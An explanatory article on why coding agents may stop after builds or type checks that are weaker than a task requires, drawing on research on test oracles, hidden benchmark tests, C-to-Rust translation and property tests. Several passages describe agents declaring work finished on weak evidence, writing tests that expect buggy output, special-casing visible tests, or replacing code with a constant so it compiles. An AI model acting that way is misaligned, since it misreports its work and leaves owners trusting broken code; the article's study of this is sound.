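# Coding agents that stop at weaker checks than the task requires

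## Coding agents and the checks they can run

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing a project's files, running commands and reading their output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A person requests a change, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and the agent edits the code and reports that the work is finished.

Before it writes that message, the agent can check its work, but the check can be too weak for the task. Suppose a calendar program wrongly shows a 29 February in 1900, and its owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent changes the code, compiles the program, sees no errors and reports that the build succeeds. The report is true, but it is almost no evidence that the calendar is now right, because compiling a program does not run it. The owner would be wrong to conclude from it that the bug is gone. People who build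 agents know this risk. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests testing whether an agent that modifies a build file runs the local validator before declaring the file complete.

### How an agent works and when it stops

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model then either requests a tool, such as a shell command that lists a directory, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. They end when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

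That stopping rule doesn't include a check. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a similar loop, which also ends when the model chooses to deliver something instead of acting again. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, for ordinary requests, Claude Code stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

Sometimes the request makes clear which check to run. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. A request to correct a calendar doesn't specify a check, so the model has to choose one. It has many options, because Claude Code can use any command that its user could run from the terminal, including build tools and scripts. A check that the agent chooses and runs on its own work is called a self-check.

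The software around the model is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness in the collection, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python, with a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code's harness offers the model 43 tools. A harness can also set its own conditions for stopping. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes deciding when validation runs and when execution may stop among a harness's jobs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change how the loop ends while the model stays the same. An observation that "the model" stopped too early is therefore about the model and harness together.

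Researchers also use "harness" for the software that sets an agent its test tasks and grades the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the agent's harness, which acts during the task, from the evaluation harness, which acts afterwards. Without a qualifier, "harness" means the agent's harness.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it did and observed during a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent has finished. A flight-booking agent may end its trajectory with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine, so people can usually look up which checks the agent ran before its closing message. Researchers can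 also repeat the task in a fresh copy of the project. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model keeps nothing in its context between runs, so each new run is another independent sample of the agent's behavior.

### The kinds of check

A check is any procedure that returns evidence about whether code meets a requirement. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains testing with a small function called isLeapYear, which is also useful for comparing kinds of checks. The function should return true for years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. The examples in the table use a hypothetical calendar program built around this function.

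| Check | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Turns source code into a program that can run; in compiled languages this includes compilation | The compiler stops at a missing bracket in isLeapYear |
| Lint | Scans source code, without running it, for patterns that often go with mistakes or poor style | The linter flags a variable that the function sets and never uses |
| Type check | Looks, without running the code, for values used in ways their declared kinds forbid | Another file passes the text "1900" where the function needs a whole number |
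| Unit test | Runs one small piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one | isLeapYear(1900) must return false |
| Integration test | Runs several components together to see whether they work across their boundaries | The calendar server stores an appointment for 29 February 2028 in its database and reads the same date back |
| End-to-end test | Uses the finished product through the interface its users would use | A script opens the calendar in a browser, turns to February 1900 and counts 28 days |
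| Property test | Generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them | For 10,000 random years, every year reported as a leap year divides by 4 |
| Differential test | Runs the old and the new version on the same inputs and lists the differences | Both versions process every year from 1600 to 2400 |

Agents combine these checks. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example of a bug fix in which Codex runs the existing tests, edits the code, reruns the tests, fixes a linting error and runs the tests again.

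The borders between the kinds of test are less tidy than a table makes them look. Bender, in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, separates unit, integration and end-to-end tests by scope, meaning how much code the test is there to validate. Google also sorts tests by size: whether they run in a single process, on a single machine, or across several. Scope and size usually go together, but not always. A test of one small date picker may have to start an entire web browser. An agent's statement that "all tests pass" gives neither the scope nor the size. (Whether one kind of check is stronger than another is a separate and harder matter.)

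Bender also warns that running a line of code doesn't verify that it worked. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. If the tests run 90 lines out of 100, coverage is 90%, even if they never check any of the results.

### The oracle problem

The oracle is the part of a check that decides whether an observed result is right or wrong. In the unit test from the table, the oracle is the comparison with "false". Whoever wrote it had to know that 1900 was not a leap year.

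The right output is easy to work out for a leap-year function, but for a program that plans delivery routes or prices insurance, perhaps nobody can give the right output for a new input without a lot of work. This is the oracle problem, and the standard survey of it is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). The survey observes that researchers had made large advances in generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances solved the problem of how to check the results against expected behaviour. It defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a record of inputs and responses, but that need not give a verdict for every record.

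The survey groups oracles by how testers get them. Specified oracles come from a formal description of what the program should do. Derived oracles come from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the particular program, because they detect behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output.

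A differential test uses the old version as its oracle, so no one has to work out the right answers. Graves reports in *Larger Testing*, another chapter of the Google book, that Google has run such comparisons for most of its products since 2001. Someone still has to decide whether each difference is a regression or a change the programmers wanted, and the old version may itself be wrong. In the calendar example, a successful repair should produce a difference at 1900, so agreement there would mean that the new version still has the old bug.

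Language models can now write the oracle or act as the judge themselves. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and classified them by what would justify the oracle's verdict. In 35 studies, the justification was a written description of the intended behaviour, such as a requirement or a comment documenting the function. In 17 it was the current code or its existing tests, and in another 17 it was only what the model had learned in training, which has no counterpart in the older survey. It was criteria supplied by a person in seven studies, a separate implementation in five and an earlier version of the program in two. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of justification limits how far anyone should trust the verdict. They present this as a conceptual claim, not a measured result.

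The distinction matters for an agent that writes its own tests, because a reader can't tell from a test where its expected value came from. An agent could take "1900 is not a leap year" from the task description. It could also run its new function on 1900, see "true", and write a test that expects "true". The second test will pass until somebody fixes the function, so it can detect later changes but not the existing bug. Human programmers make a related mistake. Graves notes that when the same developer writes the code and its unit tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests then verify that the code is "working as implemented" instead of "working as intended".

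Some evidence suggests that expected results are the hard part for models too. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write unit tests from plain descriptions of programming problems, then examined the incorrect tests by hand. On each of seven benchmarks, roughly 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output rather than the choice of input. The model is far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026, so the result is a poor guide to how often current agents write wrong tests. But it does suggest that when a test is wrong, the expected output is the first place to look.

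### False passes and false alarms

A check can pass code that does not meet the requirement (a false pass) or fail code that does (a false alarm).

Barr and colleagues formalize this for test oracles. Let *a* be the record of a test, let D(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts it, and let G(*a*) mean that the behaviour is right, as judged by a hypothetical oracle that is always correct. The oracle is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), which rules out false passes. It is complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), which rules out false alarms. In general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete.

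A false pass can also happen when the oracle is correct. Suppose isLeapYear only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. A unit test on 2023 and 2024 passes because the function is right about both years, but the function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year. The property test in the table also passes, even with 10,000 inputs, since it only checks that every reported leap year is divisible by 4. More inputs would not help, because the property leaves out the part of the requirement that the function gets wrong.

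A wrong expected value can produce both errors. If a test expects "true" for 1900, it passes the faulty function and fails a correct one. An agent that trusts the test may then break correct code while trying to fix it.

When a check fails, its output goes back into the agent's prompt and gives the model a reason to keep working, so a false alarm gets some attention. A false pass gives the model a reason to stop, and the bug can remain in the code until a user encounters it.

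### Hidden tests

Self-checks are a poor way to measure an agent because the agent chose them and may have written them. Evaluators therefore run tests hidden from the agent on its code after it has stopped. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes reported problems from popular Python projects. According to Anthropic, a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

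Hiding the tests prevents an agent from writing code to fit them. If it could see that the only test of a century year used 1900, it could add a special case for 1900 and leave 1800 wrong. Hidden tests also make it possible to count false passes, where the agent's own check passed but the hidden tests fail, probably because the agent's check missed something.

Hidden tests, like an agent's own checks, can reject sound work and approve faulty work. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it at one particular path. An agent can then do sound work and fail. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails on every one of many attempts is more likely to be broken than to be beyond the model's ability. It is harder to notice when hidden tests approve faulty work. For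 example, a hidden test suite that never tries a century year will approve the faulty isLeapYear, just as the agent's own tests did. A count of weak self-checks based on hidden tests will therefore include some sound work and miss some faulty work.

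## What a successful build or type check establishes

The agent in the calendar example truthfully told its owner that the build succeeded. How much the owner learned depends on what the compiler checked and how many incorrect programs would also have passed.

### What a compiler and a type checker examine

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) models a compiler as a function that takes a piece of text and returns a verdict on whether it is a valid program in the compiler's language, meaning that it follows the grammar and type-checks. If the compiler rejects the text, it also returns an error message.

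Compiling the code can be enough to catch a real bug. For example, suppose a function in Rust, a language with unusually strict compile-time rules, should remove a fixed-size header from a message and format the rest for a log. Its first line makes `tag`, a reference to the header inside the message. The second line deletes the header, and the third reads `tag`. Rust forbids changing a value while a reference to it is still in use, so the compiler rejects the function and points to the conflict. Making `tag` a copy of the header removes the conflict.

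*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) sorted the compilation errors in model-written C, C++, Java and Rust, and found mainly missing imports and incompatible parameter types, followed by undeclared variables. The mix varied by language, with missing imports causing 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++ but 8.1% in Java. All of these errors concern whether the parts of a program fit together, which a compiler can check without any information about the program's purpose.

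The compiler checks code without the task description, which states what the code is for. It therefore accepts both a correct `isLeapYear` function and a faulty one that only tests whether the year is divisible by 4.

### Counting the programs that a type allows

Consider a function that takes true or false and returns true or false. There are two possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such functions:

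| Function | Result for true | Result for false |
|---|---|---|
| Return the input | true | false |
| Return the opposite | false | true |
| Always return true | true | true |
| Always return false | false | false |

Suppose a coding agent has to write the function behind an on/off switch in a calendar's settings. The function takes true or false and should return the opposite. Four functions from a boolean to a boolean are possible: return the input, return the opposite, always return true, and always return false. Only the second is correct, but all four pass the type check, which rules out only functions that return another type, such as a number or text. A unit test that expects false for the input true leaves two candidates, and a second test that expects true for the input false leaves only the correct one.

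In general, *n* possible inputs and *m* possible outputs allow *m*ⁿ functions. Even if isLeapYear only had to handle the 801 years from 1600 to 2400, its type would allow 2⁸⁰¹ functions, a number with 242 digits. Nearly all of those functions are arbitrary lists of years that no agent would write, so the count overstates the danger. But the few plausible mistakes, such as forgetting the rule about centuries or the exception for 2000, also produce functions of the right type.

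The count also leaves out some behavior. In most languages, the type of a function from true/false to true/false doesn't rule out crashing, running forever, or deleting a file before returning an answer. Programmers can narrow the possibilities with more precise types. If the type for months has only twelve values, for example, nobody can pass month 13, but someone still has to decide what the function should do with the twelve valid months.

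### Cases where compiling is almost enough

A successful build sometimes comes close to showing that a change works. Suppose the agent has to rename isLeapYear to isGregorianLeapYear throughout a program in a typed language. If it misses a call, the compiler reports the line because the old name no longer exists. The program's behavior isn't supposed to change, so there is little else to get wrong. The remaining risks are mainly in places the compiler doesn't check, such as a configuration file that contains the old name as text, or another team's program that calls the function. A different function of the same type may also already have the new name, and some calls could then go to the wrong one. A text search for both names would find most of these problems.

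A type can also guarantee some of a function's behavior. *Theorems for free!* (Wadler, 1989) shows how to derive a theorem about a generic function, which works on values of any type, from its type alone. For example, a function *r* might turn a list of X into a list of X, whatever X is. Because *r* has no operations for values of an unknown type, it can reorder, drop or repeat the items, but it can't inspect them or make new ones. So applying a function *a* to every item and then applying *r* gives the same list as applying *r* first and then *a* to every item of the result. Many functions satisfy this theorem, including one that reverses the list and one that drops its first item.

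If a function *f* takes a single X and returns an X, its type guarantees that it returns its input unchanged. The theorem for this type is *f*(*a*(*x*)) = *a*(*f*(*x*)) for every function *a*. For any value *v*, let *u* be the only value of some one-value type, and let *a* be the function that sends *u* to *v*. Then *f*(*u*) must be *u*, because the type has no other value. So *f*(*v*) = *f*(*a*(*u*)) = *a*(*f*(*u*)) = *a*(*u*) = *v*. If the task was to write that function, a type check is enough to show that the code is correct.

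This argument works in the polymorphic lambda calculus, the small formal language that Wadler used, but everyday languages break its assumptions. A generic function in Rust, for example, can crash or never return. The Cambridge lecture notes *Parametricity* distinguish generic code that behaves uniformly for every type from code whose behavior can vary with the type. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations, permits code that varies. A function can test at run time whether its input is a number and, with a cast to avoid a type error, return a different number. Few tasks have types this informative anyway. isLeapYear takes a whole number, which a function can use in endless ways.

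In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so type-checking a proof verifies it without any need to test inputs. But Lean checks the statement as written, which may differ from the one its author had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Without the condition that the set is non-empty, the statement is still well-formed Lean, but it is false for the empty set and so can't be proved.

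A wrong statement is worse if it can still be proved. The theorem is that there is a point *x* in the set such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. If the quantifiers are swapped, the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which is trivially true because *x* can be *y*. Lean would accept a proof of this, and people could then cite it as if it were the original theorem.

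*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often models make mistakes like these. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, using the compiler's feedback. Of the translations, 87.2% type-checked, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as having the right meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that type-checked but failed with the judges, and confirmed 54 as real errors. One of the statements was that a non-empty set of matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the agent's translation but doesn't contain the identity.

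Newer models are much better at writing the intended statement, though Lean's check hasn't changed. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that type-checked for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of those translations, but a closer review classified only four as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Zhang and colleagues didn't review the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so the error rate is uncertain. The gap between type-checking and translating correctly looks small for textbook statements, but these results don't support the same claim about mathematics in general.

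Proofs about ordinary software have the same limit. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada for which a tool can prove that code meets a written specification on all inputs. The code must also pass tests with known answers, tests against independent implementations of the same protocols, and timing checks, because a proof can miss defects that these weaker checks catch.

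### How large the gap is

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, estimated how many real bugs a type checker would catch. They took 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects, restored the code from just before each fix, and added type annotations by hand around the faulty lines. The two type checkers they ran, Flow and TypeScript, each reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15%. A typical example of a bug they would catch is a function for adding numbers that receives 3 and the text "0" and returns "30". Of the bugs that neither tool could detect, 78% were failures to implement the specification.

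The 15% figure probably understates how many bugs type checkers catch. It covers only bugs that reached a public repository, usually after testing and review, and leaves out the many mistakes a type checker catches minutes after a programmer makes them. The figure also depends on the type system. Stricter handling of missing values let TypeScript 2.0 detect 22 bugs that version 1.8 could not. So the figure isn't an estimate of how many of an agent's bugs a type check would find today.

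Translation between programming languages gives more direct evidence about agents, because the new program's behavior can be checked against the original's. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had agents translate 21 real projects into other languages. The prompt gave the exact build command and required the build to succeed. The agents never saw the 11,616 tests, which compared behavior through the command line or a web interface. *His2Trans* (2026) evaluated several ways of translating C into Rust, including Claude Code and C2Rust, a rule-based translator. *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated C-to-Rust translation with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short programs.

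| Study | System | Compiles or builds | Behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 100% | 48.2% of hidden tests, averaged over projects |
| Li and colleagues | OpenCode with GPT-5.2 | 100% | 43.0% |
| Li and colleagues | OpenCode with Opus 4.5 | 100% | 42.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 30.4% |
| *His2Trans* | Claude Code | 100% | 80.1% of project tests |
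| *His2Trans* | C2Rust | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, compiler feedback after each draft | 72.3% | 13.0% of compiling programs match the original on every test |

The studies measure different things, so the rows are comparable only within a study. Weak checking also does not explain the whole gap. In Li and colleagues' results, the average pass rate fell from 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000, and agents often stopped after translating a fraction of a large program. A better check would have revealed the missing features, but the agents might still have been unable to write them.

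Other failures came from small mistakes. One agent translated tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, into 3,241 lines of Go with an off-by-one error in the counting. The program built, but 96% of its tests failed. The same agent's Python version of another tool couldn't start because of a syntax error, yet the benchmark had recorded a successful build. In Python, a build may amount to installing packages, so a successful build is weaker evidence than in Rust or Go.

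*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes two such errors in code that researchers had published as finished. A C function called buffer_append_n adds the first *n* characters of a text to a buffer, but the Rust version ignores *n* and adds the whole text. Rust normally warns about unused parameters, but this one's name begins with an underscore, which turns the warning off. Another function computes n² instead of n(2n − 1), so for 3 it returns 9 where the C version returns 15. Both formulas take a whole number and return one, so either would pass a type check.

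Getting more code to compile doesn't reliably get more of it to behave correctly. Zhou and colleagues ran the compiler during generation and had the model back up whenever a check failed. The number of translations that compiled rose from 217 to 246 out of 300, but the number that matched the original on every test went from 28 to 25, a difference that could easily be chance. In an older experiment, reported in *CRUST-Bench*, Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 three rounds to repair its translations of 100 C projects. With compiler errors as feedback, 69 projects built and 28 passed their tests. When the feedback also included failing tests, 54 built and 37 passed. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, however, found that compiler feedback during generation improved both compilation and functional correctness for most of the models and tasks they tried. Code has to compile before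 it can work, so removing compilation errors can help when the code is otherwise correct.

Current agents also do far better than the table suggests. *Zero2Repo* (2026) has agents write whole projects from scratch and then runs hidden tests on them. Across 17 tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed every test on 15 and at least 96% of the tests on the other two. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed at least 97% on every task. When agents like these write code that builds, it will usually work, at least on tasks of this sort.

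A successful build is often weak evidence that code is correct. Assume that correct code always builds, and let *q* be the share of incorrect code that also builds. A successful build then multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 1/*q*. If half of incorrect code builds, the odds double, but if nearly all of it builds, they barely change. Claude Code got all 21 of Li and colleagues' projects to build, so the build result couldn't distinguish the translations that passed every test from those that passed none. An agent that keeps editing until its code compiles pushes *q* towards 1, whichever model it uses. A successful build is therefore stronger evidence of correctness for a weak model's first draft than for a strong agent's finished work.

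### Good reasons to run the build first

A build is still a reasonable first check. It is fast. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 0.054 seconds for the Rust compiler to check one of their programs, and about 1.8 seconds for a TypeScript type check plus a linter, though large projects take much longer. It is also repeatable, since the same compiler with the same settings gives the same result on the same code, while a test may depend on the clock or the network. Nobody has to write a test or work out an expected result, and working out the expected result is where models' tests most often went wrong in the study by Huang and colleagues. In a compiled language, a failed build is also decisive, because there is no program to test until someone fixes the build.

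The error message also helps the model locate the problem. In the Rust logging example, it identifies the lines in conflict, but not what the function should do. The line that reads `tag` tests whether the message has high priority. An agent could remove the error by replacing that test with the constant "false". The function would then compile, but it would log every urgent message as an ordinary one.

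Zhang and colleagues compared the Lean statements GPT-5.2 wrote with and without compiler feedback. Without tools, it produced 54 statements that type-checked, of which the judges accepted 45. With Lean's feedback as its only tool, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. The 82 additional accepted statements are a good reason to give an agent a compiler, but there were also 67 more statements that type-checked and that the judges rejected. Anyone who stopped at type-checking would have accepted both groups.

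The number of attempts can help identify which passing results to distrust. Among the runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results when the agent took one or two steps, and 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Harder statements need more steps, so this doesn't prove that repeated repair damages the meaning. But if an agent's code compiles only after twenty rounds, that is a reason to run the program and look closely at what it does.

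## Ordering checks from build to property tests

A successful build is weak evidence, and a passing test is usually better. Some pairs of checks can be ranked from weaker to stronger, but most can't, because each catches faults that the other misses. The kinds of check therefore don't form a single order from builds to property tests, and an agent can't simply work up to the level its task requires.

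### What "stronger" means

A program is faulty if it doesn't meet a given requirement. Check A is at least as strong as check B if A rejects every faulty program that B rejects. In set notation, this is R(B) ⊆ R(A), where R(A) is the set of faulty programs that A rejects. A is stronger than B if it also rejects a faulty program that B accepts.

If check A is at least as strong as check B, running B on code that has passed A can't reveal a fault. If each check rejects some code that the other accepts, neither is at least as strong as the other, and requiring both is stronger than requiring either one alone.

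The definition doesn't account for correct programs, so a check that rejects every program would be the strongest. Comparing strength is therefore useful only for checks that rarely raise false alarms.

A check can have a higher average detection rate than another without being at least as strong. Suppose A rejects 90 of 100 faulty programs and B rejects five. If B's five are among the ten that A misses, A isn't at least as strong as B, and running B after A halves the number of faulty programs that get through. If A is at least as strong as B, however, its detection rate is at least as high on any collection of faulty programs. Without that guarantee, A's advantage may change with the collection, since a check that did well on human programmers' mistakes may do worse on an agent's.

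### Four checks on a bill splitter

Suppose an agent writes a Python function that splits a restaurant bill among the guests. The function takes the total in cents and the number of people, and returns each person's share in whole cents. The shares must sum to the total, and no two may differ by more than a cent. So 1000 cents split among 3 people should give 334, 333 and 333.

The agent has four checks available:

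- a type check
- a unit test that splits 900 cents among 3 people and expects 300, 300 and 300
- a property test that draws random totals and group sizes, and checks that the shares sum to the total
- an integration test that orders a €9.00 meal for three in the app and checks that the card payments add up to €9.00

One plausible mistake is to divide the total by the number of people, round down, and use the result as each person's share. This code type-checks, and it passes the integration test because €9.00 divides evenly among three people. But 1000 cents split among three gives shares of 333, which add up to 999, so the restaurant loses a cent. The property test would find a case like this almost at once, since two out of three totals fail for a table of three.

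A more unusual mistake is to charge the whole bill to one guest. The shares still sum to the total, so the property and integration tests pass and only the unit test fails.

The app can also misuse a correct function. If the app passes the total in euros, the function receives 9 instead of 900 and returns 3, 3 and 3, which is a correct split of nine cents. The unit test and the property test call the function directly, so they pass. The type check passes because 9 and 900 are both whole numbers. The integration test fails because the payments add up to €0.09 instead of €9.

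Finally, suppose a branch for a table with no guests builds its error message by adding text to a number. Python would raise an error if it ran that line, but no test splits a bill among zero people, so only the type checker examines the branch.

| Fault | Type check | Unit test | Property test | Integration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded-down share repeated for everyone | passes | passes | **fails** | passes |
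| One guest pays the whole bill | passes | **fails** | passes | passes |
| App passes euros instead of cents | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
| Type error in a branch no test reaches | **fails** | passes | passes | passes |

Each of the four checks catches a fault that the other three miss, so none is at least as strong as another. The order is partial, meaning that it ranks only some pairs of checks.

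Some pairs of checks can still be ranked. A unit test that covers both 900 and 1000 cents is stronger than one that covers only 900. In a compiled language, a passing test run includes a successful build of whatever code the tests compile. A passing test run in Python doesn't guarantee this, which is how the type error could get through three kinds of test.

### When a stricter rule finds fewer faults

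Teams often set a rule for how thorough the tests must be, such as "the tests must run every line", and leave the choice of tests to the programmer. Researchers call this rule a test criterion. Criterion C1 subsumes criterion C2 if every set of tests that satisfies C1 also satisfies C2. *Criteria subsumption*, a page from TU Delft's software testing course, gives decision coverage and line coverage as an example. Tests that take every decision both ways (100% decision coverage) also run every line (100% line coverage).

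It seems to follow that C1 is better at finding faults. Frankl and Weyuker (1993), in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods*, proved that it need not be. Zhu and colleagues (1997), in *Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of such criteria, set out the analysis. It covers criteria that sort the possible inputs into groups, which may overlap, and require at least one test from each group. Suppose group *i* contains *d*ᵢ inputs, of which *m*ᵢ make the program fail, and the tester picks one input at random from each of *k* groups. The probability that at least one test fails is

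1 − (1 − *m*₁/*d*₁)(1 − *m*₂/*d*₂) … (1 − *m*ₖ/*d*ₖ)

A stricter testing rule can be worse at finding faults, as the bill splitter that loses cents shows. For a table of three and totals from 1 to 3000 cents, the function fails on the 2000 totals that aren't divisible by 3. If a loose rule requires a test on any total, a randomly chosen test finds the fault with probability 2/3. A stricter rule requires a test on a total that is divisible by 3. It subsumes the loose rule, because any set of tests that satisfies it also satisfies the loose one. But the function splits every such total correctly, so a test chosen to meet the stricter rule has no chance of finding the fault.

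A stronger relation between criteria does guarantee better detection, as Frankl and Weyuker (1993) showed in *An analytical comparison of the fault-detecting ability of data flow testing techniques*. Dividing a group into non-overlapping parts and testing every part is a simple way to get this guarantee. The group's failure rate is a weighted average of its parts' rates, so at least one part has a rate as high as the whole group's. In the example, testing one total that is divisible by 3 and one that isn't would certainly find the fault, since 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1.

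The survey reports a qualification that Zhu added in 1996. If testers choose their tests without knowing the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop, a criterion that subsumes another does detect faults at least as well, but it requires more tests. The guarantee fails when people write tests to satisfy the criterion. An agent with a coverage target can look up which lines its tests haven't run and write tests for them, so the guarantee probably won't apply.

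Running more tests can also make up for choosing them less systematically. The survey describes simulations by Duran and Ntafos in which 100 random tests found faults better than 50 tests spread systematically over groups of inputs. Zhu and colleagues considered one of the assumed distributions of failure rates rather arbitrary, but later, more extensive simulations agreed with the result. This result gives some support to property tests, where trying more inputs takes almost no extra work once someone has written the oracle.

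### Rankings by reliability and by cost

Published rankings of checks mostly use a criterion other than strength. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists seven ways to verify an agent's work, "ordered by reliability". The first four are compilation, type checking, unit and integration tests, and linting, all labeled "deterministic". Numerical metrics are fifth, and a language model acting as judge, labeled "probabilistic", is sixth. Human review is last, although it is labeled "gold standard". The list doesn't include property tests.

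The upper part of this list ranks checks by how repeatable their results are, which is not a reason to trust a build over a unit test. The bill splitter that loses cents compiles every time, so rerunning the build won't reveal the bug. Roitman advises using a deterministic check wherever one exists and keeping model judges for criteria that no program can verify. This is reasonable as long as the deterministic check examines the right thing.

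*OpenComputer* (2026) offers some evidence for that advice, from tasks in which agents operate desktop software. On 120 completed tasks, a hand-coded verifier agreed with human graders on 113, and a model judge agreed with them on 95. But the verifier could read the application's state directly, while the judge worked from screenshots, where two values typed into one spreadsheet cell can look much like values in two adjacent cells. So repeatability may explain only part of the difference.

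The test pyramid, a diagram that Mike Cohn popularized, has a wide base of unit tests, a narrower layer of integration tests and a few end-to-end tests at the top. Tests near the top run more of the system, so they are slower and their failures are harder to trace to a cause. The pyramid is advice on how to divide testing effort. It doesn't imply that an end-to-end test catches everything the tests below it catch, and the €9.00 order is a counterexample.

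Running weak checks first can save time. Suppose a type check takes 2 seconds and rejects 10% of an agent's drafts, and an integration suite takes 600 seconds and rejects 30%. Assume that the two reject drafts independently and that the agent stops at the first failure. With the type check first, checking a draft takes 2 + 0.9 × 600 = 542 seconds on average. With the suite first, it takes 600 + 0.7 × 2 = 601.4 seconds. In general, the check with the smaller ratio of running time to rejection rate should go first. Here the ratios are 20 for the type check and 2000 for the suite, so the type check should go first even if it rejected only 1% of drafts. This ordering doesn't justify skipping the suite when the type check passes.

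### Strong and weak checks of the same kind

A check's name is a poor guide to its strength. If the restaurant app had separate types for euros and cents, the type checker would reject the call that passes euros, and the agent wouldn't need an integration test to find that bug. A unit test that looped over every total from 0 to 10,000 cents and every group from 1 to 10 people would be at least as strong as a property test that samples from that range, provided both used the same oracle.

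A property test can only find faults on the inputs it generates. Suppose the function fails above 32,767 cents, perhaps because it stores the total in too small a number type. A property test that only generates bills up to €100 will never find the fault, but a single unit test on a €500 bill would.

The property can also be too weak, like the leap-year property that only checked for divisibility by 4. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that drops some items would pass unless the test also compared the output's items with the input's.

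### Property tests that models write

Naziri and colleagues' study gives little support to the idea that models write mostly trivial properties, such as "the function doesn't crash". It covers ten widely used programs: two each of deep learning libraries, databases, system programs, compilers and engines for serving language models. The main tool, Agentic-PBT, is a prompt that directs a coding agent to read a program's code and documentation, write property tests, run them, and revise any test whose failure it judges to be a false alarm.

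With Claude Opus 5, the agent wrote 2,622 property tests. The researchers sampled 500 and had another model sort them into families by their main oracle. A model from a different company assigned the same family to 82 of 100 audited tests, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements. The table adds an example of each family for the bill splitter, and the last column gives the verdict on the version that repeats a rounded-down share.

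| Family of oracle | Share of tests | Example for the bill splitter | Catches the lost cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract: checks one outcome against a condition | 54% | No two shares differ by more than a cent | No |
| Metamorphic: compares two related runs | 21.3% | Adding one cent per guest to the bill raises every share by one cent | No |
| Differential: compares with an independent implementation | 19.3% | The shares match those from another, correct splitter | Yes |
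| Algebraic: applies an operation and then its inverse | 3.5% | Adding the shares back together gives the bill | Yes |
| Implicit: checks only that the program doesn't crash | 1.5% | The function returns without an error | No |

Only 1.5% of the tests were trivial, meaning they checked only for crashes, but that doesn't show that the rest were strong. The faulty splitter passes three of the five example properties, however many inputs the test generates. The researchers also didn't use mutation testing, which plants faults in programs to see how many each test catches.

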